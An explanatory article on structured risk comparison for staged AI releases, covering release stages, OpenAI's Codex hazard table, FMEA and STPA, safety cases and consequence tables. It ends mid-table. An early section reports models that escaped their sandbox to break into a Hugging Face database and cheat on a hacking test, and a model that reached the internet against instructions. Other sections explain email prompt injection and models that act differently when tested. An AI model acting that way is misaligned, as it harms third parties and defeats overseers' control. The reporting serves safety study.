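# Comparing the risks of deployment options in staged AI release decisions

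## Staged deployment and the choices at each stage

Staged deployment means giving people access to an AI system in steps, and deciding before each step whether to widen access and on what terms. A stage is a level of access, such as use by the developer's own staff. A gate is the decision to move to the next stage. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 this way in 2019.

Developers release models in stages because testing misses some problems. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with contributions from over 100 experts, points out that tests fail to capture the risks of new uses, and that models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them. Releasing a model to a small group first can reveal faults while few people are exposed to them. It can also mislead developers, because a few hundred careful users will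 not try everything that millions of people, some of them hostile, will try.

At each gate, the developer has several designs to choose from. A structured risk comparison is a table that shows decision-makers the risks and benefits of each design side by side.

### The stages, and which of them a developer can undo

Five stages cover most cases, though developers name them differently and some skip steps. The last stage involves the model's weights, the numerical parameters learned in training and needed to run the model.

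| Stage | Who can use the system | What the developer can take back |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Staff who train and test it, in isolated computing environments | The system itself, but not the effects of anything that gets out |
| Internal use | Employees, for practical work | Access, but not code or decisions that already rest on its output |
| Vetted partners | Outside organisations that pass a check | Access, but not what partners have already learned or built |
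| Public hosted service | Anyone with an account, while the model runs on servers the developer controls | Access, but not harm already done; fixes reach every user |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Nothing reliably, since copies persist |

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release, from fully closed to fully open. Bengio and colleagues list seven, with separate levels for sending requests to a model through code and for fine-tuning it, which means training it further for the user's own purpose. They also divide downloadable models by what is released with the weights and under what licence. Their lowest level covers both research and internal use, where users cannot interact with the model at all.

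That is too coarse for a risk comparison, because a model can harm outsiders before it has any outside users. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models without their usual guardrails cheated on a test of hacking ability. They escaped their isolated environment and broke into a database that held the answers, belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. A day earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that another unreleased model had hacked its way onto the internet and posted its benchmark results publicly, against instructions. OpenAI pulled the second model back, but it could not undo the intrusion at Hugging Face.

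Insiders are also a hazard at this stage. Researchers often work with variants that lack the public version's refusals, and Transformer raises the possibility that an insider could use such a variant in an attack or give its weights to a foreign government. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that outsiders know much less about how companies decide on internal use than about how they decide on public release. Some of the researchers it cites suspect that companies may largely lack formal rules for deciding on internal use.

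Hosted access is the clearest example of a stage that a developer can reverse. Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic (the developer of the Claude models) offered to a small group of vetted partners, became unavailable in 2026 under US export controls. Anthropic later restored it for a set of US organisations with the government's approval, according to the announcements on its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, and apologised to its customers for the disruption. Turning off a service becomes more disruptive as more customers build on it, so a public service is probably less reversible in practice than in principle.

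Developers cannot fully recall model weights once people can download them. Platforms such as Hugging Face can delete their copies, which stops many casual users, but a motivated person can find the model rehosted elsewhere or stored on someone's disk. The developer also cannot make anyone install a repaired version. Theft can create the same situation without any decision to release. Stolen weights can circulate like published ones, and the thief may hold a more capable model than any the public can download. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of model weight theft. Still, the risk of an option that keeps weights private depends on the developer's security as well as its release policy.

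### A choice among designs

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls the common division of releases into open and closed a false dichotomy, and adds that even the risks of "open-sourcing" depend on exactly which components a developer publishes. The risks of more restricted releases also depend on their details. A deployment option is a complete design for one stage, specifying who gets access, by what route, with which safeguards and from when.

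Anthropic's current top models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, are the same model deployed in two ways. Fable is for general use, with safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Mythos is available only to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists. On one benchmark of scientific work, Fable scores 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards step in. On that test, at least, the safeguards reduce performance only slightly for ordinary scientific users. Anthropic reports only the Mythos score for its cybersecurity benchmarks, so readers can't tell how much hacking ability Fable retains.

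Monitoring also varies among vetted customers. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to check for misuse. Some security customers already had an arrangement for Anthropic to store none of their data, and they may keep that arrangement until Anthropic introduces automated checks on data held in the customer's own infrastructure. A table that puts all "vetted partners" in one column would hide the fact that Anthropic can review past conversations from only one of these groups.

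This kind of monitoring depends on how users reach the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises what researchers call structured access, in which a developer offers a model only through an interface it controls and can therefore enforce rules, monitor use and revoke access. The paper proposes sorting users into tiers by purpose and having regulators run the tiers, so who controls access is also a design choice.

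Developers also choose what the system is allowed to do. They can let a model answer questions but bar it from posting to the internet or editing files. This prevents whole classes of accidents, but it is unsuitable for products meant to act on the user's behalf.

Timing also matters, because waiting can change which options exist. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes how Anthropic first restricted a model of this class to a handful of organisations, on the ground that no existing safeguards were sufficient, then launched a public version with new safeguards less than three months later. In November 2026 Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models so that its safety measures could keep up, and announced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release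 of advanced AI models to improve safety*. "Release now" and "release in two months with better filters" therefore deserve separate columns.

A developer chooses the users, access route, filters, monitoring, tool permissions and timing of a deployment. With only two settings for each of these six features, there are 64 possible designs. Nobody seriously compares all 64, so some person or team shortens the list before anyone draws up the comparison table.

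### Hazard, impact, likelihood, mitigation, residual risk

If an AI assistant can read a person's email and send replies, a stranger can email that person a message with a hidden instruction to forward the latest contract to a particular address. Security researchers call this a prompt injection. According to figures that developers reported for models released between May 2024 and August 2025, the share of such attacks that succeeded within ten attempts had fallen but was still relatively high.

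A hazard is a condition or behaviour of the system that can lead to harm, here the assistant's tendency to obey instructions it finds inside a message. The impact is the resulting harm, in this case a stranger obtaining a confidential contract, and assessors grade it by severity. Likelihood is the probability of that harm, which depends on how many hostile messages arrive and how often the assistant obeys them.

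Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 such messages reach users each month and the assistant obeys 2% of them, causing 20 leaks. A mitigation is a measure that lowers the likelihood or severity of a harm. The developer might require the user's approval before the assistant writes to an unfamiliar address, which perhaps stops 15 of the 20 leaks. It might also bar the assistant from opening folders marked confidential, which would make the remaining leaks less serious. Residual risk is the risk that remains after mitigation. Here it is five leaks a month, mostly of less sensitive documents, as long as users read what they approve. If they start approving requests out of habit, the number of leaks rises back towards 20.

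These terms follow the usage of safety engineering. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) follows the EU's AI Act in defining risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. It uses "risk source" where other standards use "hazard", and treats the two as essentially the same concept. General management standards use "risk" more loosely, for any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including good effects. A company that mixes the two senses can end up treating a commercial opportunity as offsetting a danger to the public.

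Every number in the example depends on how the model is deployed as well as on the model itself. In a trial among 200 employees, hardly any hostile email would arrive, though the documents at stake might be more sensitive. If the developer published the weights, other people could build email assistants without the approval step, because that step is part of the developer's application, not the model. The hazard is the same in all three cases, but the likelihood, severity and available mitigations differ, so assessors have to rate each deployment option rather than the model alone.

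### From a list of hazards to a decision

The standard process for managing risk is much the same in medicine, aviation and AI. In Ziosi and colleagues' account, it starts with planning, when the organisation sets the scope of the assessment and the criteria for acceptable risk. Assessors then identify hazards and the ways they could lead to harm. They analyse the likelihood and severity of each one and compare the result with the criteria. If a risk is too high, they mitigate it and reassess, because a mitigation can fall short or create a new hazard. If the residual risk is still unacceptable, the developer has to add further mitigations, halt the deployment or recall the system.

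Safety standards rank mitigations by how reliable they tend to be. Designs that remove the hazard come first, protective devices second, and information for users last. For the email assistant, a version that cannot send messages would be in the first group, the approval step in the second, and a warning on a help page in the third. Many of the safeguards developers add to an AI model, including filters and monitors, seem to belong to the second group.

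Developers can recall a hosted service, so they can reasonably move it to the next stage with some doubts left and reassess as evidence comes in. Once weights are available for download, recall is no longer possible, so any reassessment that might change the decision has to happen before the release.

Gipiškis and colleagues consider evaluation the hardest step because it mixes technical and moral judgement, and they argue that neither the safety engineers nor their managers should settle the moral part alone. Engineers in older industries can often look up an approved risk threshold, but AI developers mostly set their own. According to Bengio and colleagues, no established mechanism exists for checking a developer's judgement of acceptable risk before release. There is also no settled way to combine risks as different as fraud and biological weapons into one verdict on a system, or to decide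 whether a single unacceptable risk should make the whole system unacceptable.

A more important limit for comparing options is that the process assesses only whether a single design's risk is acceptable. It offers no way to choose between two designs that both pass.

### Three documents that readers confuse

A hazard table has one row for each hazard of a single design, listing its causes, effects, rating and mitigations. The email assistant's table would have rows for hazards such as hidden instructions and replies sent to the wrong person. Many companies also keep a risk register, a similar list that names an owner for each risk and a plan for dealing with it. Both documents help a team improve its current design, but neither includes the designs the team decided against.

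A consequence table lists options against criteria, and each cell records how an option does on a criterion. For the email assistant, the options might be a staff trial, a service for 50 partner firms, a public service with the approval step, and downloadable weights. The criteria might include expected leaks, the sensitivity of what leaks, usefulness to customers, and the ability to withdraw the release. Much of the risk information comes from hazard tables, ideally one for each option. Hazard tables don't record usefulness, so that information has to come from another source.

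A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) propose a narrow form for AI, in which the developer argues that the probability of catastrophe will stay below a threshold, such as 0.1%, during a stated period. The developer first describes the setting and the whole system, including its human reviewers and supporting software. The developer then names the outcomes it must rule out, justifies its assumptions about the setting, and argues that neither the parts of the system nor their interactions are likely to produce those outcomes. Extending the period requires a new assessment.

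Engineers developed safety cases for mature technologies, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that where hazards are numerous and poorly understood, a well-organised argument can create a false sense of safety. As a partial remedy, Clymer and colleagues propose reviewing a "risk case" against the system alongside the developer's case for it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, treats full safety cases as something to build towards and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

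A safety case can be sound and still not mention a safer alternative. Suppose the public email assistant meets its threshold, but limiting it to 50 firms would have served nearly as many needs with a tenth of the leaks. Of the three documents, only the consequence table has a place for the limited release, and only if somebody listed it as an option. Decision-makers at a gate therefore need to know what such a table can establish about their options, and outsiders, who see at most the version of the table the developer publishes, need to know how much of the choice it reveals.

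## How a hazard table works: OpenAI's analysis of Codex

Codex was a language model that OpenAI trained on public code to write short programs from descriptions in ordinary English. Customers reached it through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send prompts to a model and receive its output. Codex also powered GitHub Copilot, which suggests code while a programmer types. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced the model, included a short hazard analysis, partly to encourage other large research projects to publish one. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) then set out the scales, decision rules and sample rows of OpenAI's method. The ratings are long out of date for coding models, but the table shows every step from naming a hazard to deciding what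 to do about it.

### Testing the model before rating it

A risk assessment normally starts from a system whose abilities and weaknesses engineers already know. Khlaaf and colleagues did not know these for Codex, so they tested its capabilities first, which they concede may seem backwards. They gave the model programming tasks that grew more complex or more loosely specified. Codex did well with two or three related variables but struggled with four or more. It failed tasks that required several processes running at the same time to coordinate. It could fill in a single function or module but struggled to plan a program that spanned several modules.

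These failures later supported a low likelihood rating for the most serious hazard in the sample table. They are weaker evidence than they seem, because Codex's success often depended on a single word in the prompt. A user who kept rephrasing the request might have got further than the testers. The tests were also laborious to repeat, because human experts had to interpret the outputs.

The authors then looked for hazards in six areas: applications, alignment (whether the model does what its user intends), system design, law and regulation, defence and security, and economic and environmental effects. The hazards they found ranged from insecure code to lost programming jobs. Programmers might also trust the model so much that they stop checking its work, which the authors compared to falling asleep at the wheel.

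### Two scales, 20 combinations, four decisions

Assessors have to agree on what counts as harm before they can grade it. The authors found standard industrial definitions too narrow for language models, so they defined four losses:

- Direct harm includes physical or psychological injury, damage to property or the environment, and violations of human rights.
- Incitement, manipulation or radicalisation means that the model's output is a significant cause of someone harming people or joining an extremist group.
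- Discriminatory harm means that the output contributes to systemic harm against a group.
- Consequential error means that the output leads people or institutions into mistaken judgements that make lives worse. A wrong answer about whom a celebrity is dating does not count.

Severity has four categories. Catastrophic (1) covers death, permanent total disability, direct harm, loss of the system, and irreversible, significant environmental damage. Critical (2) covers permanent partial disability, injuries, manipulation or discrimination that may put several people in hospital, and consequential errors that affect many people. Major (3) covers injuries or errors that affect a few people, and minor (4) covers injuries or errors with no long-term effect.

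These definitions leave room for disagreement. The catastrophic category includes "direct harm" without qualification, and the paper's examples of direct harm include abusive text that causes someone to suffer, so a literal reading would rank an abusive reply alongside a death. Lost jobs have no obvious category, because they are neither an injury nor an error of judgement.

The authors rated likelihood on five levels, from frequent (A) to improbable (E), based on a US Department of Defense safety standard. Safety engineers typically multiply a hazard's probability by its severity, but Codex was too new for the necessary data to exist, so the authors chose a category for each hazard, guided by their capability tests. They combined the severity number and likelihood letter into a "hazard risk index", such as 2B for critical and probable. Each of the 20 possible values belongs to one of four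 decision bands.

| Severity | A: frequent | B: probable | C: occasional | D: remote | E: improbable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: catastrophic | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Acceptable with review |
| 2: critical | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Undesirable | Acceptable with review |
| 3: major | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Undesirable | Acceptable with review | Acceptable with review |
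| 4: minor | Acceptable with review | Acceptable with review | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

If a risk is rated unacceptable, the developer must stop operations and fix the problem immediately. If it is rated undesirable, senior managers decide whether to accept it. "Review" means a review by management.

Whoever sets the grid's boundaries makes some moral choices before any hazard is assessed. No hazard in the "improbable" column needs more than a management review, even if it could kill many people. A minor fault that happens constantly (4A) gets the same treatment as an improbable catastrophe (1E). The paper does not explain why the boundaries are where they are. Such grids also have mathematical flaws, but somebody would still have to make these choices if the flaws were fixed.

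### Three rows from source to verification

The sample table has eight columns, which appear here as rows. "Control" is the safety engineers' word for a mitigation.

| Column | Safety-critical systems | Biased code | Repeated bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard source | Applications: integration into safety-critical systems | Applications: all uses | Alignment |
| Hazard description | States or others gain unchecked ability to build such systems | Codex writes code with biases that harm or favour particular groups | Given code that contains a bug, Codex adds more buggy code |
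| Trigger event | Someone describes an aerospace or weapons system, and Codex writes part of it | A programmer asks for code that classifies people by gender, race or another sensitive trait | A programmer who is improving existing code includes a bug in the prompt |
| Effects | Malicious groups find it easier to build systems that kill or injure people | The finished application misgenders people and reinforces stereotypes | The finished software endangers its users' security and privacy |
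| Initial index | 1E | 2B | 2B |
| Controls | Rate limits; limits on nested and helper functions | Usage and access policies; blocked outputs; documentation; curated training data | Code analysis and security tools; targeted training; documentation |
| Index after controls | 3E | 2C | 2C |
| Verification | Continuous evaluation of capabilities | Red teaming; continuous evaluation of capabilities | Red teaming; human evaluation |

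For biased code and repeated bugs, the controls move the rating from 2B to 2C. This change takes each hazard out of the "unacceptable" band and leaves the decision to senior managers, so these are the most consequential judgements in the table. The evidence for them is thin. Khlaaf and colleagues cite a concurrent study that also found security flaws in Copilot's suggestions, which is evidence that the hazard exists but not that the controls reduce it. They report no before-and-after measurements, and write that how far each mitigation lowers the index is "still an open question". The verification column lists methods such as red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, but gives no results. The tables alone don't show whether moving from "probable" to "occasional" halves the rate of harm or cuts it a hundredfold.

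Some of the controls are also weak by nature, such as documentation, which appears in both rows. Information for users is usually the least reliable kind of mitigation. A tool that scans suggested code for flaws seems more likely to reduce the number of vulnerable programs.

The safety-critical row is harder to explain, because its severity falls two levels, from catastrophic to major, while its likelihood stays at "improbable". Rate limits cap how many requests a user can send, so one would expect them to make a weapons project slower or less likely to succeed, not to make the weapon less deadly. OpenAI may have reasoned that a restricted Codex could contribute only to smaller systems, though it does not say so. Or perhaps only the severity could fall, because the likelihood was already in the lowest category. The ratings before and after the controls, 1E and 3E, are both in the "acceptable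 with review" band, so the controls did not change the decision.

The new severity rating could still affect later decisions, since the authors expected this risk to grow as models improved. If a better model made the hazard "remote" instead of "improbable", a catastrophic rating would send the decision to senior managers (1D), while a major rating would still require only a review (3D). If the hazard became "occasional", a catastrophic rating would stop operations (1C), while a major rating would let senior managers accept the risk (3C). The change in rating was unexplained and made no difference in 2022, but it would have loosened the table's requirements for a more capable successor.

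In fairness, the authors offer these rows as a simplified illustration, and OpenAI may have held better evidence internally.

In the biased-code row, the authors note beside the initial rating that they considered the distribution of harm, as well as its probability and severity, when a hazard might fall mainly on one group. This is sensible because an average over all users can hide serious harm to a few of them. But the index has no symbol for distribution, and the authors give no rule for adjusting the other two ratings to account for it. Readers can't tell whether the concentration of harm raised the severity from 3 to 2 or made no difference. The cell for the rating after mitigation contains only "2C", which doesn't show whether the remaining harm still falls on the same people.

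### How much mitigation is enough

Khlaaf and colleagues divide mitigations into those a developer could adopt immediately and those that need long-term research or investment. They do not rank the mitigations, because costs and benefits differ between systems. They recommend that developers follow a principle from British safety law and make residual risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which they take to mean balancing a measure's safety benefits against the actual cost of implementing it.

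Under the legal test, an employer can refuse a safety measure only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the money, time or trouble it takes and the risk it would avert, so slightly outweighing the risk is not enough. *ALARP "at a glance"*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), traces the test to a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment against which employers still measure their duties. HSE also cites the principle that cost should carry less weight as the risk increases.

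Suppose a code scanner for Codex would cost $3 million and prevent $2 million worth of harm (both figures are invented). If the developer weighed costs and benefits equally, it would reject the scanner. Under the gross-disproportion test, it would probably have to adopt the scanner, because a cost of one and a half times the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. If the scanner cost $200 million, the developer could reasonably decline it.

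The Codex table doesn't give enough information to check whether OpenAI had met either version of the test. It has no column for cost, and it doesn't list the mitigations that the team rejected. It also doesn't show whom each mitigation would burden. The authors recommend rate limits as a main safeguard until developers are confident they have dealt with the other hazards, even though such limits also restrict harmless users.

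### Finding hazards through failures or through control

The Codex team began with areas where harm might arise. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which engineers have used since the 1940s, instead begins with the parts of a system or the steps of a process. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. Analysts list the ways each part or step can fail, along with the effects and causes. They score each failure from 1 to 10 on severity, likelihood and detection, where a detection score of 10 means that existing checks are least likely to catch the failure. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000.

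If the repeated-bugs hazard had invented scores of 7 for severity, 6 for occurrence and 8 for detection, its risk priority number would be 7 × 6 × 8 = 336. A scanner that catches most vulnerable suggestions might lower the detection score to 3 and the total to 126. In FMEA, the occurrence score would stay at 6 because the model still makes the mistake just as often, and the lower detection score would show that the mistake is now more likely to be noticed. The Codex index has no detection score, so the same improvement can only appear as a lower likelihood or severity.

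System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) comes from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson's work on accidents in complex systems. According to *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), it starts from the premise that most accidents in systems that rely heavily on software begin with unsafe interactions between components that are each working as designed. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes four stages. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could cause them. They then draw a control structure, a diagram of which people and machines direct which others and what feedback they receive. For each control action, such as an instruction, they ask whether it could cause a hazard by being absent, being present, coming at the wrong time or lasting the wrong length of time. Finally, they work out what could lead to each unsafe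 action.

The email assistant's approval step for unfamiliar addresses can go wrong in all four ways. The assistant might fail to ask because a hostile address resembles a colleague's. It might ask so often that the user approves every request out of habit. It might ask only after uploading the attachment, or treat one approval as valid for the rest of the day. An FMEA limited to the assistant's own failures could miss the habitual approvals, because no component has broken when they happen.

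Rismani and colleagues tried both methods on text-to-image systems. They covered the processing of training data, the integration of the model into a product, and its use by an artist. They drew on workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight industry experts, and the lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each analysis. For data processing, each method produced 22 entries. Using both methods, they found that a filter for non-English text might remove new English words. With STPA, they also found problems between teams, such as the responsible-AI team sending its filtering requirements too late for the product team to use them.

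The equal totals mean little, because the same person led both analyses and could carry ideas from one to the other. The extra entries from STPA are more informative, because they follow from including the teams in the diagram. But STPA does not rate likelihood, so its results would need further work before anyone could place them in the Codex grid.

### What the PHASE study found

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) turns STPA into a guide for AI systems called Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE). Rismani, the lead author, carried out the analyses on three systems, while other participants mainly supplied information. For a Dutch model that predicts sepsis in premature infants, Rismani used a published study and met a developer and a data scientist. For a Canadian insulin-dosing algorithm, Rismani met two researchers monthly for eight months. The third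 case built on the earlier text-to-image work, with its eight interviews and 15 artists, so it adds little independent evidence. Students on a graduate course later tried the guide, and the team revised it using their feedback.

The sepsis analysis identified nine unsafe control actions in data collection, 12 in model development and 12 in clinical use. For example, a physician might order a blood test too late, or the model might raise so many alarms that staff begin to ignore them. The model could pass an accuracy audit and still contribute to a death if a physician wrongly trusted or misinterpreted its alerts.

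Hospital policy also changed the control diagram. Physicians sit above the model when they are free to ignore its alerts, but below it when the hospital requires them to use the system, because the model then constrains their decisions. The same model, with the same accuracy, can therefore create different hazards under two deployment options.

The team found that STPA's steps suited AI but needed some additions. One was a class of scenarios in which retraining, updates or wider use change a system faster than its safeguards adapt. These scenarios are relevant at every gate in a staged release, because widening access is one such change.

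The study shows that STPA can identify plausible hazards that testing a model alone would miss, but not that the lists are complete or that using them prevents harm. The sepsis model was still running in the background for research, and clinicians were not acting on its output, so the hazards of clinical use were predictions. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon recommend that several analysts work on the same system and compare their lists, because the results depend on each analyst's values and assumptions.

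### Hazard analyses from 2025 and 2026

Developers' published safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but Mylius found no description in them of a systematic method for identifying hazards. The case for adopting one rests partly on a pilot at Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months used one such method, STPA, to analyse the reliability of a service. They found defects, and catching these earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The result is encouraging given the modest amount of work involved, but the estimate is retrospective and concerns conventional software failures.

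In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to AI coding agents inside a generic frontier developer. They based their model of the developer mainly on public documents. They set FMEA aside because people could lose control of such agents gradually, through interactions in which no single part fails. They also rejected numerical risk models, partly because no catastrophic loss of control has occurred, which leaves no data for estimating a rate.

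Carlucci and colleagues found that the public documents name someone who can temporarily expand a deployment before an audit, but nobody with matching authority to scale it back. They caution that companies may have someone with that authority without disclosing it. If they do not, a staged release plan that relies on withdrawing access when something goes wrong has a serious gap. A table of model faults would be unlikely to reveal that gap, because the gap concerns who can make a decision.

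The authors expect that other analysts would draw different control structures from the same documents and find different hazards. They regard this as normal for qualitative methods, which make judgements open to inspection without removing them. This variation is more of a problem when a developer compares designs, because if different teams analyse an internal trial and a public service, some of the difference between their hazard lists will come from the teams rather than the designs.

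Language models could reduce the labour involved, as Mylius suggests, but they also introduce hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to an AI tool for safety analysis. It identifies hazards such as unrecorded model calls, reports issued with unresolved errors, and tampered system descriptions that influence the analysis. A developer that uses such a tool to fill in its hazard tables would also need to assess the tool.

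### One design, before and after mitigation

Khlaaf and colleagues used the Codex API as their reference point, so the two index columns compare the API without controls to the API with them. If OpenAI had also considered publishing the model's weights, it would have needed a second table that left out the rate limits and output filters. The biased-code hazard might have stayed at 2B in that table.

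Even two complete tables might not settle the choice between deployment options. Suppose a trial with 20 companies and a public API both end up rated 2C for repeated bugs. Both decisions would go to senior managers, but the identical ratings wouldn't show that the public API could spread vulnerable code to thousands more products.

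## Setting several options side by side

The consequence table, which sets options against criteria, comes from structured decision making, a method for groups settling disputes over rivers, forests and other public resources. As Gregory and colleagues (2012) describe it in *Structuring Environmental Management Choices*, the group first agrees on the question, then on its objectives and a way to measure each one. It develops alternatives only after that, then estimates their consequences and discusses the trade-offs. Fixing the objectives early makes it harder for people to choose criteria that favor an option they already prefer.

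Gregory and colleagues explain the table with three imaginary flights from Vancouver to New York.

| Criterion | Flight 1 | Flight 2 | Flight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $2,000 | $1,200 | $600 |
| Travel time | 6 hours | 5 hours | 10–12 hours |
| Comfort (5 is best) | 3 | 2 | 1–3 |

They set comfort aside because the ratings are too uncertain to separate the flights. Flight 2 is cheaper and faster than Flight 1, so Flight 1 is a dominated option, meaning that another option matches or beats it on every criterion shown and beats it on at least one. Before rejecting it, the traveller should ask whether the table leaves out anything important. This matters here because Flight 1 has a higher comfort score than Flight 2 and would not be dominated if the traveller trusted the ratings. The traveller then has to decide whether saving five to seven hours is worth an extra $600. The answer depends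 on the traveller's preferences and finances, so the table can't provide it.

Unlike a traveler choosing between flights, a developer has to design its own options. Groups in British Columbia also had to do this when they used this method for 23 plans to manage water at hydroelectric facilities. In a typical case, the group began with extreme alternatives, such as the best plan for fish and the best plan for electricity revenue, then combined their elements. Some of the combinations were better for both fish and power. The group dropped flooding from the table after finding that none of the alternatives affected it. A release team could begin with the safest and the most useful designs it can think of, then look for combinations.

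A small table may be enough to make the decision. Larger tables are harder to use, and *Consequence Tables*, a guide from the intergovernmental biodiversity panel IPBES, warns of poor outcomes unless people can reduce the problem to two or three options and two or three objectives. Multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA), whose classic textbook is by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, adds a way to combine the criteria into one score. Gregory and colleagues treat this step as optional, and think a well-structured table and careful discussion are enough for a large share of environmental decisions.

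### Formats made for AI releases

Medicines regulators set a drug's benefits and risks side by side in similar tables, but the best-known formats for AI releases do not. Solaiman's gradient is the nearest thing to a standard list of release options. Its considerations for choosing among them include misuse, the concentration of power in a few companies, and how easily outsiders can audit a system. The main trade-off is that more open systems are easier to study but harder to control. The gradient orders options by openness without estimating how any of them would perform, and two public services with very different filters would sit at the same point on it.

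A model may not stay in the release category that a table assigns it, so the estimate for a hosted service should include the chance that the model becomes downloadable. In one of Solaiman's cases, Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted model in 2022 before releasing the weights. The weights leaked 12 days later.

Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, uses checklists. With *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023), a developer selects a type of model and a type of release and receives the relevant items from a set of 22 guidelines. All 22 apply to frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, with restricted access. The guidance recommends staged releases and restricted access for frontier models until developers have demonstrated adequate safeguards, but this is a general rule,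 and the checklist starts from a release type that the developer has already chosen. The organisation's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) has separate checklists for restricted frontier models, closed frontier models and openly released general-purpose models, so a developer could complete two of them and still not know which release would cause less harm.

AWS's *RAIRC04-BP02 Consider trade-offs between release criteria* comes closer to a trade-off table. It suggests a matrix of conflicting goals, such as privacy and explainability, and a written record of the thresholds chosen and the reasons for them. This helps a team tune one design rather than choose between designs, though the written reasons would be useful in either case.

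The fourth format compares the risks of options but not their benefits. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out six steps for estimating how much misuse releasing a model's weights would add compared with a reference point, such as a hosted version of the same model. They acknowledge that this is not a complete method for release decisions, because it has no way to weigh added benefits against added risks and does not count what society loses when a developer withholds a model. Developers who want to compare risks and benefits in one table therefore have to create their own.

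### Four ways to release a model that finds software flaws

Suppose a developer has a model that is very good at finding software flaws. Criminals could use it to break into systems, and maintainers could use it to fix the flaws. The developer estimates two consequences for the first year of each option. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Option | Serious misuse incidents | Flaws fixed (thousands) |
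|---|---|---|
| Hold (no release) | 0 | 0 |
| Vetted partners | 1 | 6 |
| Filtered public service | 2 | 10 |
| Downloadable weights | 6 | 12 |

Incidents jump for downloadable weights because the developer can no longer monitor how the model is used. In a comment to the US government, OpenAI (2024) described working with Microsoft to detect and disrupt state-backed hackers using its hosted models. It could not have done this if the hackers had run the models on their own hardware. The public service still has two incidents because filters are imperfect. As Kapoor and colleagues point out, looking for vulnerabilities is not in itself misuse, so a developer has trouble telling attackers from defenders.

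None of the four options dominates another, because each step down the table brings more incidents and more repairs. Suppose someone proposes giving the vetted partners access without monitoring, which would lead to 1.5 incidents and the same 6,000 repairs. The monitored version dominates this option because it has fewer incidents and as many repairs, so the team can apparently cross out the unmonitored one.

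Adding a column for partner confidentiality changes the result of the comparison, because some partners may be security firms whose contracts forbid them to share clients' code.

| Option | Serious misuse incidents | Flaws fixed (thousands) | Partner confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted partners, monitored | 1 | 6 | Developer can read submitted code |
| Vetted partners, unmonitored | 1.5 | 6 | Developer keeps no record |

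The unmonitored version is now better on one criterion, so the monitored version no longer dominates it, even though the original estimates haven't changed. The concern is realistic, since Anthropic let some security customers keep an arrangement under which it stores none of their data.

Whether one option dominates another therefore depends on which criteria the table includes, and people can exploit this. A team can make an option it dislikes look worse by leaving out the criterion on which it does well, or rescue a weak option by adding a criterion late. People can also leave out a criterion innocently. *Making Decisions for Policy and Practice*, a guide for conservationists, notes that they may not mention a value because nobody asked, or because they did not expect the decision to affect it. One sign of a hidden value is lukewarm support for an option that seems to beat all the others.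 In AI decisions, revenue is an obvious candidate. OpenAI gave two reasons for its 2020 decision to offer its language model GPT-3 through an API: it could respond to misuse more easily, and the income would help pay for its research. A table with columns only for misuse and public benefit would have left out the second reason.

### From four options to one winner

None of the options left among the original four is dominated, so the developer has to decide how many extra repairs would make up for an extra incident. Decision analysts call this a value trade-off, which Keeney (2002) defines in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* as the gain on one objective that compensates for doing less well on another.

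MCDA usually starts by putting the criteria on a common scale. Here the best value in each column scores 1 and the worst scores 0. Zero incidents score 1 and six incidents score 0, so an option's safety score is 1 minus its incidents divided by 6. Its benefit score is its thousands of repairs divided by 12. If incidents have weight *w* and repairs have the remaining weight, 1 − *w*, then:

total score = *w* × safety score + (1 − *w*) × benefit score

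| Option | Safety score | Benefit score | Total score | Total if *w* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 1 | 0 | *w* | 0.50 |
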